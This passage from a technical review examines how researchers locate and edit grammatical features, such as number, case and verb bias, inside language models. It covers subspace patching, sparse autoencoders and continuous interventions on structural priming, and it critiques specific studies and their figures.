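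MLPs are a likely place to find disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. At 100%, the model favored neither name.

| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
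|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the learned direction removed almost half of the preference, although swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. In the residual stream, the learned direction worked with or without its disconnected part, defined here as the part not read by the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Makelov and colleagues consider this second direction a success for DAS. They tested on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting does not explain the results. They even found an effective direction in the MLP's neurons after replacing its weights with random numbers.

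### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations vary across inputs in many directions, some of which later layers will ignore, so a direction that represents something the model uses may lie partly in the ignored space. A test that penalises this will rule out good directions.

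They demonstrate it on the three-neuron network, where Makelov and colleagues consider the direction of the third neuron, (0, 0, 1), genuine. Removing the part of this direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third neuron's direction fails the test.

That calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the swap formula requires, gives an output of exactly 5. But the dormant direction also passes the rescaled test, because this network has a single output and both directions have the same remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5. The example shows how a dormant pathway can arise, but the test can't distinguish the two directions in it. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in such a small network, since rotating the three axes can exchange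 the roles.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They object that a preference can shrink by half without changing the predicted name, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already made the better argument on this point, which is that several components usually contribute to one prediction, so a single component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the predicted name.

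The reply is stronger on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and did not test it on others, so the direction may do no more than produce the one answer it was trained on.

The two groups agree about the residual stream. In that stream, Wu and colleagues' DAS direction changed the predicted name in 70% of cases, compared with 4% in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignore. Both studies led by Boguraev edit the residual stream and test on new sentences, so the objection applies less strongly to them than to edits inside an MLP.

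A learned direction can exaggerate an effect even in the residual stream. In GPT-2's residual stream, the learned direction had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for swapping the entire activation. Comparing the two takes one extra run per sentence pair and no training. If a direction for grammatical number changes the verb at a location where swapping the entire activation barely does, the model probably does not use the activation at that location to determine the verb's number.

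## Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far start from a grammatical feature and look for its direction. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without naming any feature in advance. It learns thousands of directions, called dictionary features, that can be combined to rebuild a model's activations. Researchers then search these for ones related to number, tense or case.

### Taking an activation apart

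An SAE writes an activation h as

h = b + Σ fᵢvᵢ + ε.

The baseline b is the same for every activation, and the vectors vᵢ are the dictionary features, each of length 1. The coefficient fᵢ is the amount of vᵢ in this activation. The error ε is the part of the activation that the sum does not reproduce.

The list is usually several times longer than the activation, but for any one token only a few dozen coefficients are above zero. To compute them, the SAE multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds an offset to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights, the baseline and the directions to minimise, over a large sample of text,

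‖ε‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The second term is the sparsity penalty. Without it, an SAE with so many dictionary features could copy the activation entry by entry, which would teach us nothing. The penalty also makes the coefficients somewhat too small, since shrinking them lowers the penalty. Newer SAEs avoid this by selecting the active features separately, or by keeping only the k largest coefficients.

Suppose the list contains "plural" = (1, 0) and "person" = (0.6, 0.8), the baseline is zero, and the activation at "authors" is (3.2, 1.7). With a coefficient of 2 for each, the sum is (3.2, 1.6) and the error is (0, 0.1). To make the noun singular, one sets the coefficient of "plural" to 0 and keeps everything else unchanged, including the error. The edited activation is (1.2, 1.7).

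In general, changing the coefficient of dictionary feature j from fⱼ to c gives

h′ = h + (c − fⱼ) vⱼ.

Editing an SAE feature moves the activation along a fixed direction, as in steering. The SAE provides the direction and an estimate of how much of it is already in the activation.

Passing only the sum to the next layer, without the error, would change the model's output even if no coefficient were altered. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in Llama-3-8B. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal prediction loss and 0 is its loss with the activation set to zero, the reconstruction alone scored 0.93 for English and 0.81 for Chinese. Keeping the error avoids this problem, but it also preserves any information the error contains about grammatical number.

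### What the decomposition assumes

The method assumes that activations are sums of directions and that only a few directions are present at once, each in a positive amount. If a model encoded a grammatical feature in a curved arrangement, a single dictionary feature would not fit it.

The directions do not have to be at right angles. In the example, "plural" and "person" overlap, so the dot product of the activation with "plural" is 3.2, of which 2 is the coefficient of "plural" and 1.2 comes from "person". One round of INLP along "plural" would subtract all 3.2 and so remove part of "person" as well, whereas the SAE edit subtracts only 2. The SAE edit has this advantage if the list matches the directions the model uses.

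Good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found features the model learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M that explained 80% to 90% of the variance in most parts of the model. SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia with its initial random weights, which had learned no language, explained about the same share. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on labelled concepts. Both reconstructed activations well, but the ordinary SAEs matched the concepts less closely.

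Training a sparse autoencoder requires only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasises. But identifying which learned features correspond to grammatical number requires labels, and studies differ most in how they do this.

### Grammar shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues investigated whether a model uses the same directions for a grammatical feature in different languages, such as past tense in French and Turkish. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each model they trained an SAE on the residual stream after the middle layer, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

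To find the relevant dictionary features, they first trained a separate probe for each combination of language and grammatical feature, using sentences in the 23 languages that linguists had annotated. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each dictionary feature contributed to each probe's output, and kept the top 32.

For the same grammatical feature, the lists of most influential dictionary features overlapped by up to 50% between languages. Overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists, so two lists of 32 reach 50% when they share about 21. Random lists of that length would rarely share any. One dictionary feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Overlap was about the same in Llama as in Aya, which suggests that a model can learn shared grammar without a balanced mix of languages.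 But both SAEs learned their features mainly from English, so they may lack directions specific to other languages, which would inflate the overlap.

The average overlap between lists for different grammatical features was much lower, at 13.9%, but the lists for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many languages express these two features with a single form, such as French "il".

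They also removed dictionary features from the activations and retested the probes. Removing every feature in the top 32 for at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy for Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounts for nearly all of the effect.

The SAE learned its directions without labels, but the researchers used the same probes to choose which directions counted as grammatical and to measure the effect of removing them. The drop to 61% therefore shows that the probes rely on these directions, but not whether the model does. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some dictionary features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model generated.

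### Changing the grammar of a translation

The translation experiments test the model's own behaviour. The researchers gave Llama two example translations and had it translate a sentence between two of four languages: English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one dictionary feature each for tense, number and gender by reading the texts in which the shared candidates were active. At every step of generation, they set the chosen feature's coefficient at the last token to a multiple of its highest value in 20 million tokens of text, and left the reconstruction error unchanged.

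To score an edit, the researchers generated the translation with and without it, fed both versions back into the unedited model and compared the probes' labels. Efficacy was the share of 64 examples in which the label for the target changed. Editing a single dictionary feature was often enough to change the label, though often not for some grammatical features.

Selectivity, the share of examples in which no other probe changed its label, was generally high. But an edit that does nothing scores 100% on this measure, whereas it would score 0% on the one Klerings and colleagues used for tense and aspect. The high selectivity here therefore does not contradict their finding that steering tense often changes aspect.

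The test sentences came from templates. On more natural sentences, the edits sometimes failed or made the model repeat itself, and the researchers had to tune the coefficient for each language and grammatical feature. They suspect that these problems arise partly because the large coefficients lie outside the range that occurs in ordinary text. For steering in general, *AxBench* (2025) reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

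### Subjects and objects in ambiguous sentences

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, chose dictionary features by their effect on the next word, without a probe. They used sentence openings with two possible structures:

- After the politician signed the bill
- The guitarist knew the song

In the first type, a comma should come next if "the bill" is what the politician signed, and "was" should come next if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. In the second type, the choice is between a full stop and "was". Pythia-70M preferred the comma in the first type and "was" in the second.

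Hanna and Mueller estimated how much each dictionary feature affected the difference between the two probabilities. They kept the 65 strongest for the first type and 155 for the second, then labelled them by hand using texts that activated them. Most of these features in the lower layers detected a single word, such as "the". Some in higher layers detected subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. One was active mainly on objects and on nouns after prepositions, roughly where English uses "her" instead of "she". Pythia may therefore track something like case even on nouns, whose form doesn't show it.

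They then changed the reading of "the bill". At "bill", they set the coefficients of the subject detectors to 2 and those of the object detectors to 0. They also set the detectors for the end of a clause to 2 at "signed" and 0 at "bill". This made "was" the more likely continuation in Pythia. In the guitarist sentence, they turned on the object detectors and turned off the detectors for subjects and for verbs that introduce a clause, which made the full stop more likely. The edits also worked on a collection of nearly 16,000 sentences. In Gemma-2-2B, the edits worked with a coefficient of 100 instead of 2, because coefficients in its SAEs are generally larger.

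Doing the same to random dictionary features had no effect. Setting random features to 0 is a weak control, because most dictionary features are already 0 at any given word. Setting them to 2 is a fairer comparison.

The selected dictionary features were enough to change the model's choice but do not fully explain it. When Hanna and Mueller kept only these features and the lowest layers, and set all other features to zero, Pythia's preference was 20% of its normal size for the guitarist type and 348% for the politician type. Getting close to 100% took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma.

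In the unedited model, more than half of the interpretable detectors for each reading were active, with a coefficient above zero, so the edit shifted an existing balance between the two readings.

### Good detectors, weak edits

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched more broadly, for 145 linguistic properties taken from textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, ranging from past tense to politeness. For each property, they collected 50 sentences that have it and 50 edited versions without it, then looked for matching dictionary features in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

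The ranking combines two probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability that a dictionary feature that was off switches on when the edit adds the property. Necessity is the probability that the feature switches off when the edit removes the property. For English word forms, the selected dictionary features averaged 0.73 for sufficiency and 0.80 for necessity.

These figures depend on the sentence pairs. One of the published examples turns "I like these books" into "I like these book", which removes the plural but also creates an agreement error. A dictionary feature that distinguishes the two sentences may be responding to the missing plural or to the error.

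Jing and colleagues edited the output by setting one coefficient to 10 to strengthen a property, or to 0 to weaken it. Human readers could not easily see the effect, so the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether the property had become more or less prominent. The table shows how often its judgments matched the intended change, with the result for random dictionary features after the slash.

| Property | Strengthened (%) | Weakened (%) |
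|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 / 4 | 48 / 44 |
| Linking verb ("is", "seems") | 52 / 24 | 48 / 40 |
| Politeness | 60 / 32 | 44 / 20 |

Strengthening the past tense made a difference of about four outputs in 50 trials, and weakening it made a difference of two. Jing and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects as clear for every property they tested. They suggest that turning off one dictionary feature does little because others compensate. But when they edited up to four related ones together, for simile and politeness, the results hardly improved. The features in each group were all in the same layer, so dictionary features in other layers could still have compensated.

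Clamping one coefficient at 10 is also a crude test of tense, because the sentence has a past-tense verb at only one or two tokens. Klerings and colleagues found that an edit changes a verb's tense only if it comes just before the verb.

Jing and colleagues also compared English with Chinese and found less overlap for word forms and syntax than for meaning and politeness. This seems to conflict with the large overlaps Brinkmann and colleagues found for grammatical features. However, only two of the 24 properties Jing and colleagues compared concerned word forms, and Chinese has little inflection to compare.

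### Measuring number with 367 verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov, whose evidence that models leave the singular unmarked was discussed under erasure, studied a single grammatical feature in far more detail. They trained SAEs on what each attention step and each MLP in Pythia-70M adds to the residual stream, rather than on the residual stream itself. This shows which part of the model contributes a given piece of information. In their notation, 4:mlp:961 is number 961 in the list for the MLP of layer 4, counting layers from 0. The prefix "we" refers to the embeddings, the starting vectors for each token, and "wu" to the vectors that score the next word.

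They began by replacing the usual comparison of "is" with "are". Both words also form the progressive ("is writing"), and "has" and "have" form the perfect, so a dictionary feature might affect these verbs for reasons unrelated to number. Their score uses 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token and which rarely occur as nouns. For each verb they take

ln [ p′(singular form) / p′(plural form) ],

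where p′ is the probability after the edit, and multiply it by a weight and two penalties:

- The weight is −1/ln(q), where q is the verb's total probability before the edit. A verb with q = 0.5 gets a weight of 1.44, and one with q = 0.0001 gets 0.11. Pythia often prefers the wrong form of very unlikely verbs, so these would otherwise add noise.
- One penalty reduces a verb's contribution if the edit changes the combined probability of its two forms.
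- The other penalty reduces the whole score if the edit changes the total probability of words other than these verbs.

The sum over all verbs measures how strongly the model prefers singular forms. Unlike the log odds-ratio, it penalises edits that make both forms unlikely.

### Filtering and swapping

Scoring an edit to every dictionary feature on every sentence would take too long, so Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for those whose coefficients separate singular from plural sentences. They used Cliff's delta:

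δ = P(plural coefficient is higher) − P(singular coefficient is higher),

where the two coefficients come from a random plural sentence and a random singular one. It is 1 or −1 if the two groups do not overlap at all, and near 0 if they overlap heavily. They kept dictionary features above 0.7 or below −0.7. If there are no ties, 0.7 corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. This step needs minimal pairs but no trained classifier.

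They then tested what the remaining candidates do by swapping coefficients within each pair. Take "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". The model reads the plural sentence, but at "dogs" one dictionary feature takes the coefficient it has at "dog". The singularising strength is

(score after the swap − plural score) / (singular score − plural score).

If the score is 2.5 for the singular sentence and 0.5 for the plural one, and the swap raises the plural sentence's score to 1.5, the strength is 0.5. The swap has moved the model's preference halfway to its value for the singular sentence. The same calculation in the other direction gives the pluralising strength.

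Because the new coefficient comes from a real sentence, the researchers did not have to pick a multiple of the maximum, unlike in the translation experiments. They also used swaps to find connections between dictionary features. The coefficient of 5:attn:966 at the last word promotes plural verbs. When they gave 0:mlp:134 its singular coefficient at a plural subject, the coefficient of 5:attn:966 moved on average 75% of the way to its own singular value.

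### A feature that changes the verb without being used

Early in the project, feature 4:mlp:961 looked like what the researchers wanted. Raising its coefficient at the last word of openings such as "The man that the dog sees" strongly and consistently promoted the plural forms of many verbs, across many sentences.

In these sentences, the next verb has to agree with "man". Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the unedited coefficient of 4:mlp:961 is high when "dog", the noun inside the relative clause, is plural, whether "man" is singular or plural. So Pythia does not use 4:mlp:961 to make the verb agree with "man", even though setting it by hand produces the right change.

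The edit worked because this direction pushes later layers toward a plural verb, regardless of what produced it. This is a milder version of the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described. The direction varies in normal sentences, so it is not dormant, but here it varies with the wrong noun. Even a careful test of the edit's effect on the verb could not have revealed this. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore also require a dictionary feature's coefficients to differ clearly between singular and plural sentences of the same construction, which they check with Cliff's delta.

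None of the three earlier SAE studies applied this check to the sentences in which they made their edits. Hanna and Mueller came closest, because they chose dictionary features by the estimated effect of removing each feature's activation in those sentences. They could not have chosen a feature that was inactive there.

### How Pythia-70M carries number to the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced grammatical number from the subject to the verb by linking the swaps into chains. They found that it follows one of three routes, depending on the sentence.

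| Route | Path | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No hop | The subject is the last word, so no attention is needed | The man that the **dog** |
| One hop | From the subject to the last word | The **man** in the park |
| Two hops | From the subject to the word after it, then to the last word | The **man** that the dog sees |

Sentences with words between the subject and verb use both the one-hop and the two-hop route. This fits the suggestion that the two patterns Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2 reflect whether attention has to carry grammatical number to another position.

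The two-hop route involves two successive suppressions. At the word after a singular subject, 2:attn:1119 is active and suppresses 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs. A plural subject suppresses 2:attn:1119, so 4:attn:429 is no longer suppressed at the last word. The most important step in every construction was also a suppression. By default, wu:3016 promotes singular verbs, and plural subjects work mainly by reducing it. Some dictionary features directly promote plural verbs, but they matter less.

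The two-hop route also explains some of Pythia's mistakes. After a plural subject, 4:attn:429 is active at every word of the relative clause, including where the next verb should be singular. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the plural number of "lawyers" interferes. Removing 4:attn:429 from the last word eliminated much of this interference. Unlike the other edits in this section, this one corrected the model's grammar by removing a misplaced feature.

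The list for the embeddings had several dictionary features for plural nouns. One was strongest for people ("men", "children", "farmers"), another for objects ("lamps", "trucks"), and a third for art, learning and religion ("songs", "novels", "saints"). Each of these mixes number with something else, so editing just one would also slightly change the noun's meaning. Other plural features behaved almost identically. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some directions that the model represents as one.

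The best dictionary feature for plural verbs also favoured the French "sont" and Portuguese "são" (both "they are") and the Italian "hanno" ("they have"). Brinkmann and colleagues also found sharing across languages, using probes.

### Is the singular just the absence of plural?

For most constructions, the search in Pythia-70M found dictionary features for plural nouns but none for singular nouns. This is one of the reasons Solinsky and Pakhomov call singular the default in what linguists call a privative system. To check whether this holds in larger models, they trained SAEs on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their quick method for finding candidate features missed important ones in these models, so they tested every dictionary feature individually, 16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama.

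Each of the larger models had one dominant dictionary feature for grammatical number, plus one or two weaker ones in some constructions. All of these features marked plural except we:5548 in Llama, which was more active for singular nouns. That feature mattered only in openings where the subject is the last word, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions.

The table shows the strongest dictionary feature in each model. The first number is its singularising strength and the second is its pluralising strength.

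| Opening | Pythia-70M (we:97) | Gemma-2-2B (we:533) | Llama-3.1-8B (we:440) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man in the park | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| The man that the dog sees | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.46 / 0.69 |
| The man that the dog | 0.74 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 0.37 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark from a plural noun had two to four times the effect of adding it to a singular noun. In Llama, adding it had the larger effect in every construction.

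The claim that singular is the default rests on two kinds of evidence, the shortage of singular dictionary features and the unequal strengths. The first is weaker than it looks, because an SAE may leave the singular unmarked even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model encodes number symmetrically, with singular nouns at −1 on some axis and plural nouns at +1, and 70% of nouns are singular. An SAE with non-negative coefficients can represent this in three ways:

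| Baseline | Dictionary features | Average total of coefficients per noun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "singular" at 1 and "plural" at 1 | 1.0 |
| −1 | "plural" at 2 | 0.6 |
| +1 | "singular" at 2 | 1.4 |

All three reproduce the activations exactly, but the second has the lowest sparsity penalty. The SAE would learn a mark for plural and none for singular because plural is rarer. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of using a penalty, but the second option has a similar advantage there, because it takes up one of those places for only 30% of nouns. Hanna and Mueller make the related point that a dictionary feature is active only if it moves the activation away from its average.

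The example is simplified. Most words in a vocabulary are not nouns, so the baseline would not normally equal the singular value. But a dictionary feature for "noun" could supply that value instead if its direction had a small singular component.

SAE training discourages negative coefficients, which Solinsky and Pakhomov treat as support for their conclusion. They reason that a singular mark would have needed its own positive dictionary feature, and they found hardly any. This doesn't follow, because a dictionary feature that is positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones marks both values, yet their analysis would count it as a plural feature. They also mention that negative coefficients were fairly common in practice.

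The unequal strengths are better evidence, at least for Pythia. If the rest of the activation stays the same, the two swaps move it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the constraint on the coefficients can't by itself make one swap more effective. The difference must come from how the model responds. For "The man that the dog sees", Pythia had eight relevant dictionary features in the embeddings. Their singularising strengths add up to 3.60 and their pluralising strengths to 0.79. Removing any one of several plural marks has a much larger effect than adding one, as if the model treated a noun as plural only when most of the marks were present. Singular could reasonably be called the "default" in this sense, although this concerns how later layers use the marks rather than whether a singular mark exists.

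On this evidence, Llama does not fit the pattern. Adding a single plural mark to a singular noun moved Llama's preference 67% to 96% of the way to plural, further than removing the mark moved it toward singular. The only evidence for the claim in Llama is its shortage of singular dictionary features, which the SAE itself may have produced.

The search in Pythia also found dictionary features for singular nouns in a set of longer sentences. Brinkmann and colleagues list dictionary features for singular number too, but a probe can recognise a singular noun by the absence of plural marks, so their list doesn't show that Llama has a separate mark for it. The pattern in Pythia is reversed for verbs, where wu:3016 favours singular forms and matters more than its plural counterpart.

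Solinsky and Pakhomov note that linguists have long described the plural as the marked value in human languages, and that plural nouns produce stronger brain responses than singular ones in several languages. They think the asymmetry comes from the language itself rather than from the learner. One could test the claim about models without an SAE by projecting the activations of singular nouns, plural nouns and words without number, such as prepositions, onto the difference between the singular and plural means. The words without number should lie close to the singular nouns if singular is only the absence of plural, and between the singular and plural nouns if the model marks both values.

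## Editing graded grammatical preferences

An edit to English number has only one other value to aim for. Other grammatical properties are matters of degree, so an edit needs a target value. One of these is verb bias. English speakers can say "gave her a book" (the double-object form) or "gave a book to her" (the prepositional form), and verbs differ in how strongly they favour one over the other. Thothathiri and Levshina (2023), in *Updating constructions*, counted both forms in a large collection of American English:

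| Verb | Double-object form (%) |
|---|---|
| give | 83.6 |
| show | 73.6 |
| offer | 43.7 |
| throw | 29.0 |
| bring | 14.8 |
| slide | 6.8 |

Linguists have traditionally sorted such verbs into those that allow both forms and those that allow only the prepositional one. In *Investigating representations of verb bias in neural language models*, Hawkins, Yamakoshi and colleagues (2020) collected about 50,000 human judgments on 200 verbs from both groups. The groups overlapped heavily, with the verbs forming a continuum. A linear regression could predict these judgments from GPT-2's activations at the verb, even in the earliest layers. Verb bias can therefore be read from the activations, but showing whether the model uses it requires editing them.

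### Structural priming

People tend to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered. Psychologists call this structural priming, and language models show it too. After "The girl gave the boy the ball", a speaker is more likely to say "The baker sent the lady the cake" than "The baker sent the cake to the lady". The first sentence is the prime and the second is the target.

Priming is stronger when the prime's verb rarely appears in the primed structure, which is called the inverse frequency effect. For example, "bring" is rare in the double-object form, so "brought the boy the ball" should prime that form more strongly than "gave the boy the ball" does. A common explanation is that people predict the structure from the verb and adjust their expectations in proportion to their error.

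Evidence is mixed on whether people learn more from surprising sentences. In *Do children learn from their prediction mistakes?*, Fazekas, Jessop and colleagues (2020) tested 72 children and 72 adults. Both groups shifted towards whichever form they had encountered with unexpected verbs, but the immediate effect on the next sentence was reliable only in adults. Thothathiri and Levshina analysed 88 adults who had heard familiar verbs in new proportions of the two forms. They found that old and new experience both affected what the adults said, but found no sign that surprising combinations had a larger effect.

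Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for the effect in language models. They measured a model's preference as

p(prepositional sentence) / [ p(prepositional sentence) + p(double-object sentence) ].

A verb's bias is the average of this ratio over many sentence pairs without a prime, so 1 means always prepositional and 0 means always double-object. In Llama-2-13B, using sentences with pronouns such as "him" as the recipient, the fitted preferences after a prime were:

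| Prime | Prime verb's bias 0 | Prime verb's bias 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Double-object | 25.6% | 15.7% |
| Prepositional | 43.4% | 37.5% |

In both rows, the more surprising prime shifts the model further towards that prime's structure, and both lines slope downwards. The effect was less consistent in other Llama-2 models and absent from GPT-2, although GPT-2 did show ordinary priming.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, also found inverse frequency effects. They point out that human text already contains the pattern, so a model might learn it from text without computing any error. The models' verb preferences poorly matched those of humans, which is a good reason to measure verb bias separately for each model.

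These studies score sentences that the researchers supply. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) reports that when models write their own completions, structural priming occurs alongside closer similarity to the context in words and meaning.

### The smallest change that reaches a chosen value

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, developed a method for setting verb bias to any chosen value. It starts with a set of vectors, each labelled with a value y:

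1. Run a principal component analysis and describe each vector by its coordinates on the first k components.
2. Rescale each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the resulting list of coordinates z.
3. Fit a regression that predicts g(y) as β₀ + β · z.
4. Choose a target value y* and calculate the required rise, r = g(y*) − (β₀ + β · z).
5. Add Δz = (r / ‖β‖²) β to z.
6. Undo the rescaling and the principal component analysis to get the edited vector.

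Verb bias, y, lies between 0 and 1. The function g maps this interval onto the whole number line, so that the regression can't predict an impossible value such as 1.2. A common choice for g is ln[y/(1 − y)], which increases by about 2.8 when the bias rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

Suppose two components have coefficients β = (3, 4) and the required rise is 5. Since ‖β‖² = 9 + 16 = 25, the change is (5/25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). This change produces the required rise, because 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and its length is 1. Changing only the second coordinate would take a step of 1.25, and changing only the first would take 1.67.

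The change is the smallest possible in the rescaled coordinates, but not necessarily in the original ones. If the two components have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the change in original units is (6, 0.8). A much shorter change, about (0.09, 1.24), would give the same rise, but it would rely almost entirely on the component that varies little. Zhou and colleagues prefer the longer change, which makes more use of the component that varies a lot, because it keeps edited vectors closer to natural ones.

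The rescaling also makes the method similar to LEACE, which erases information in one step. With ordinary linear regression, each coefficient equals the covariance between its rescaled coordinate and y, because the coordinates are uncorrelated. After the rescaling is undone, the edit therefore moves the vector along its covariance with the label. For a label with two values, this is the direction of the difference between the class means, as far as the k components capture it. LEACE moves the vector along the same difference to remove the information, while this method sets a new value.

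Step 6 rebuilds a vector from k components, which loses whatever the other components contained. Adding only the change to the original vector would avoid this.

### Editing the bias of 22 verbs

Zhou and colleagues edited steering vectors extracted from primes. For each combination of 22 verbs and the two structures, they built sequences of sentences that all used that verb and structure. They saved the activation at the verb of the last sentence, which comes before the words that reveal that sentence's structure. They averaged the activations from ten sequences to get each vector, and made 50 vectors for each combination, or 2,200 in total.

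To imitate priming, they added a vector to the activation at the verb of a new sentence, which the model read without context. They measured the model's preference between the two forms on 250 sentence pairs per target verb. The target verb always differed from the verb in the prime. The results below are for Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers. Two Llama-3 models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

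Before any editing, the vectors reproduced the effect of priming only from about layer 15 on. In those layers, vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional form, and vectors from double-object primes lowered it. At layer 10, both kinds often shifted the preference in the same direction. One reason may be that each vector is an average activation rather than a difference between two averages, so it also contains what the two kinds of prime share.

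For the edits, the researchers kept 50 principal components and changed the five with the largest coefficients. Changing only one, or all 50, made no significant difference. They compared four conditions. For each condition, they fitted a line through the 22 prime verbs, plotting the model's preference for the prepositional form against the verb's original bias.

| Condition | A bias of 0.2 becomes | A bias of 0.8 becomes | Slope of the line |
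|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 0.8 | positive |
| Flipped | 0.8 | 0.2 | negative |
| Fully prepositional | 1 | 1 | about flat |
| Fully double-object | 0 | 0 | about flat |

The flipped condition is the best evidence that the edit changed verb bias, for the same reason that reversing number is better evidence than erasing it. The slopes were the same for both kinds of prime, and prepositional primes still produced a stronger preference for the prepositional form overall. The edit therefore changed the verb's effect without removing the effect of the prime's structure.

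The two fully biased conditions are less exact than they appear in the table. On a scale like ln[y/(1 − y)], 0 and 1 correspond to minus and plus infinity, so the target of an edit has to be a value just short of them. Choosing 0.999 instead of 0.99 raises the target on that scale from 4.6 to 6.9, so the strength of these edits depends on an arbitrary choice.

The regression could also have memorised the verbs, since it had 50 coordinates and only 22 different bias values to predict. To check, Zhou and colleagues held out each verb in turn and predicted its bias from a regression trained on the other 21. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was weak in the first few layers but reached about 0.8 around layer 10, so the regression generalises to new verbs at least from there on. Edits already had an effect at layer 5, but the direction is harder to interpret at a layer where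 it predicts new verbs poorly.

Even if the direction generalises to new verbs, it may encode something besides bias. In Thothathiri and Levshina's counts, all the verbs of caused motion, such as "throw" and "slide", favour the prepositional form. A direction for "motion" would predict bias fairly well, even for a verb left out of training. A minimal pair can't separate motion from bias, because replacing the verb to change its bias also changes the meaning. Amini and colleagues had the same difficulty with the gender of Spanish nouns such as "puente".

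### A priming effect with the wrong slope

The positive slope in the unchanged condition is the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. In ordinary priming, a double-object sentence with "bring" should push the model further towards the double-object form than one with "give". The slope is positive because an added vector from a verb that favours the prepositional form carries some of that preference over to the target sentence. Longer contexts strengthened the effect of the prime's structure, but the verb's own bias was still detectable.

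Zhou and colleagues therefore asked whether the vectors contain an error signal that this procedure fails to use. They defined it as

e = b − s,

where b is the prime verb's bias towards the prepositional form, and s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object one. With the corpus figures above, "bring" in the double-object form has an error of about 0.85, and "give" in the same form has an error of 0.16. A positive error should move the model towards the double-object form, and a negative one towards the prepositional form.

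A linear regression predicted this value for verbs left out of training, with a rank correlation that peaked at 0.91 in the middle layers. But the error is always positive for double-object primes and always negative for prepositional ones. If the correlation was calculated over all 44 combinations of verb and structure, structure alone would give a correlation of about 0.87. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that structure partly dominates the signal.

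They then edited the error by reversing its sign or setting it to −1 or 1, and compared the results with those for unedited vectors. The edits had no noticeable effect at layer 10, but from layer 15 on they shifted the model's preference as predicted. The following example shows what the edits require for two double-object primes:

| Edit | Change in e for a verb with bias 0.1 | Change in e for a verb with bias 0.9 |
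|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Set to −1 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Set to 1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

A more negative change should push the model further towards the prepositional form. Zhou and colleagues therefore predicted that all three edits would favour that form more for the second verb than for the first, with the largest difference when the sign is reversed, and they found this pattern.

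However, the pattern follows largely from the sizes of the requested changes. Moving the vectors by these amounts along any direction that affects the choice of structure could produce a similar pattern. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the output by degrees, but not that Llama computes a prediction error and learns from it.

Llama-2-13B shows the inverse frequency effect when the prime is in its context, but adding an unedited vector produces priming without that effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture a temporary preference for a structure, while the error-driven part of priming may require a change in how the model processes the next sentence.

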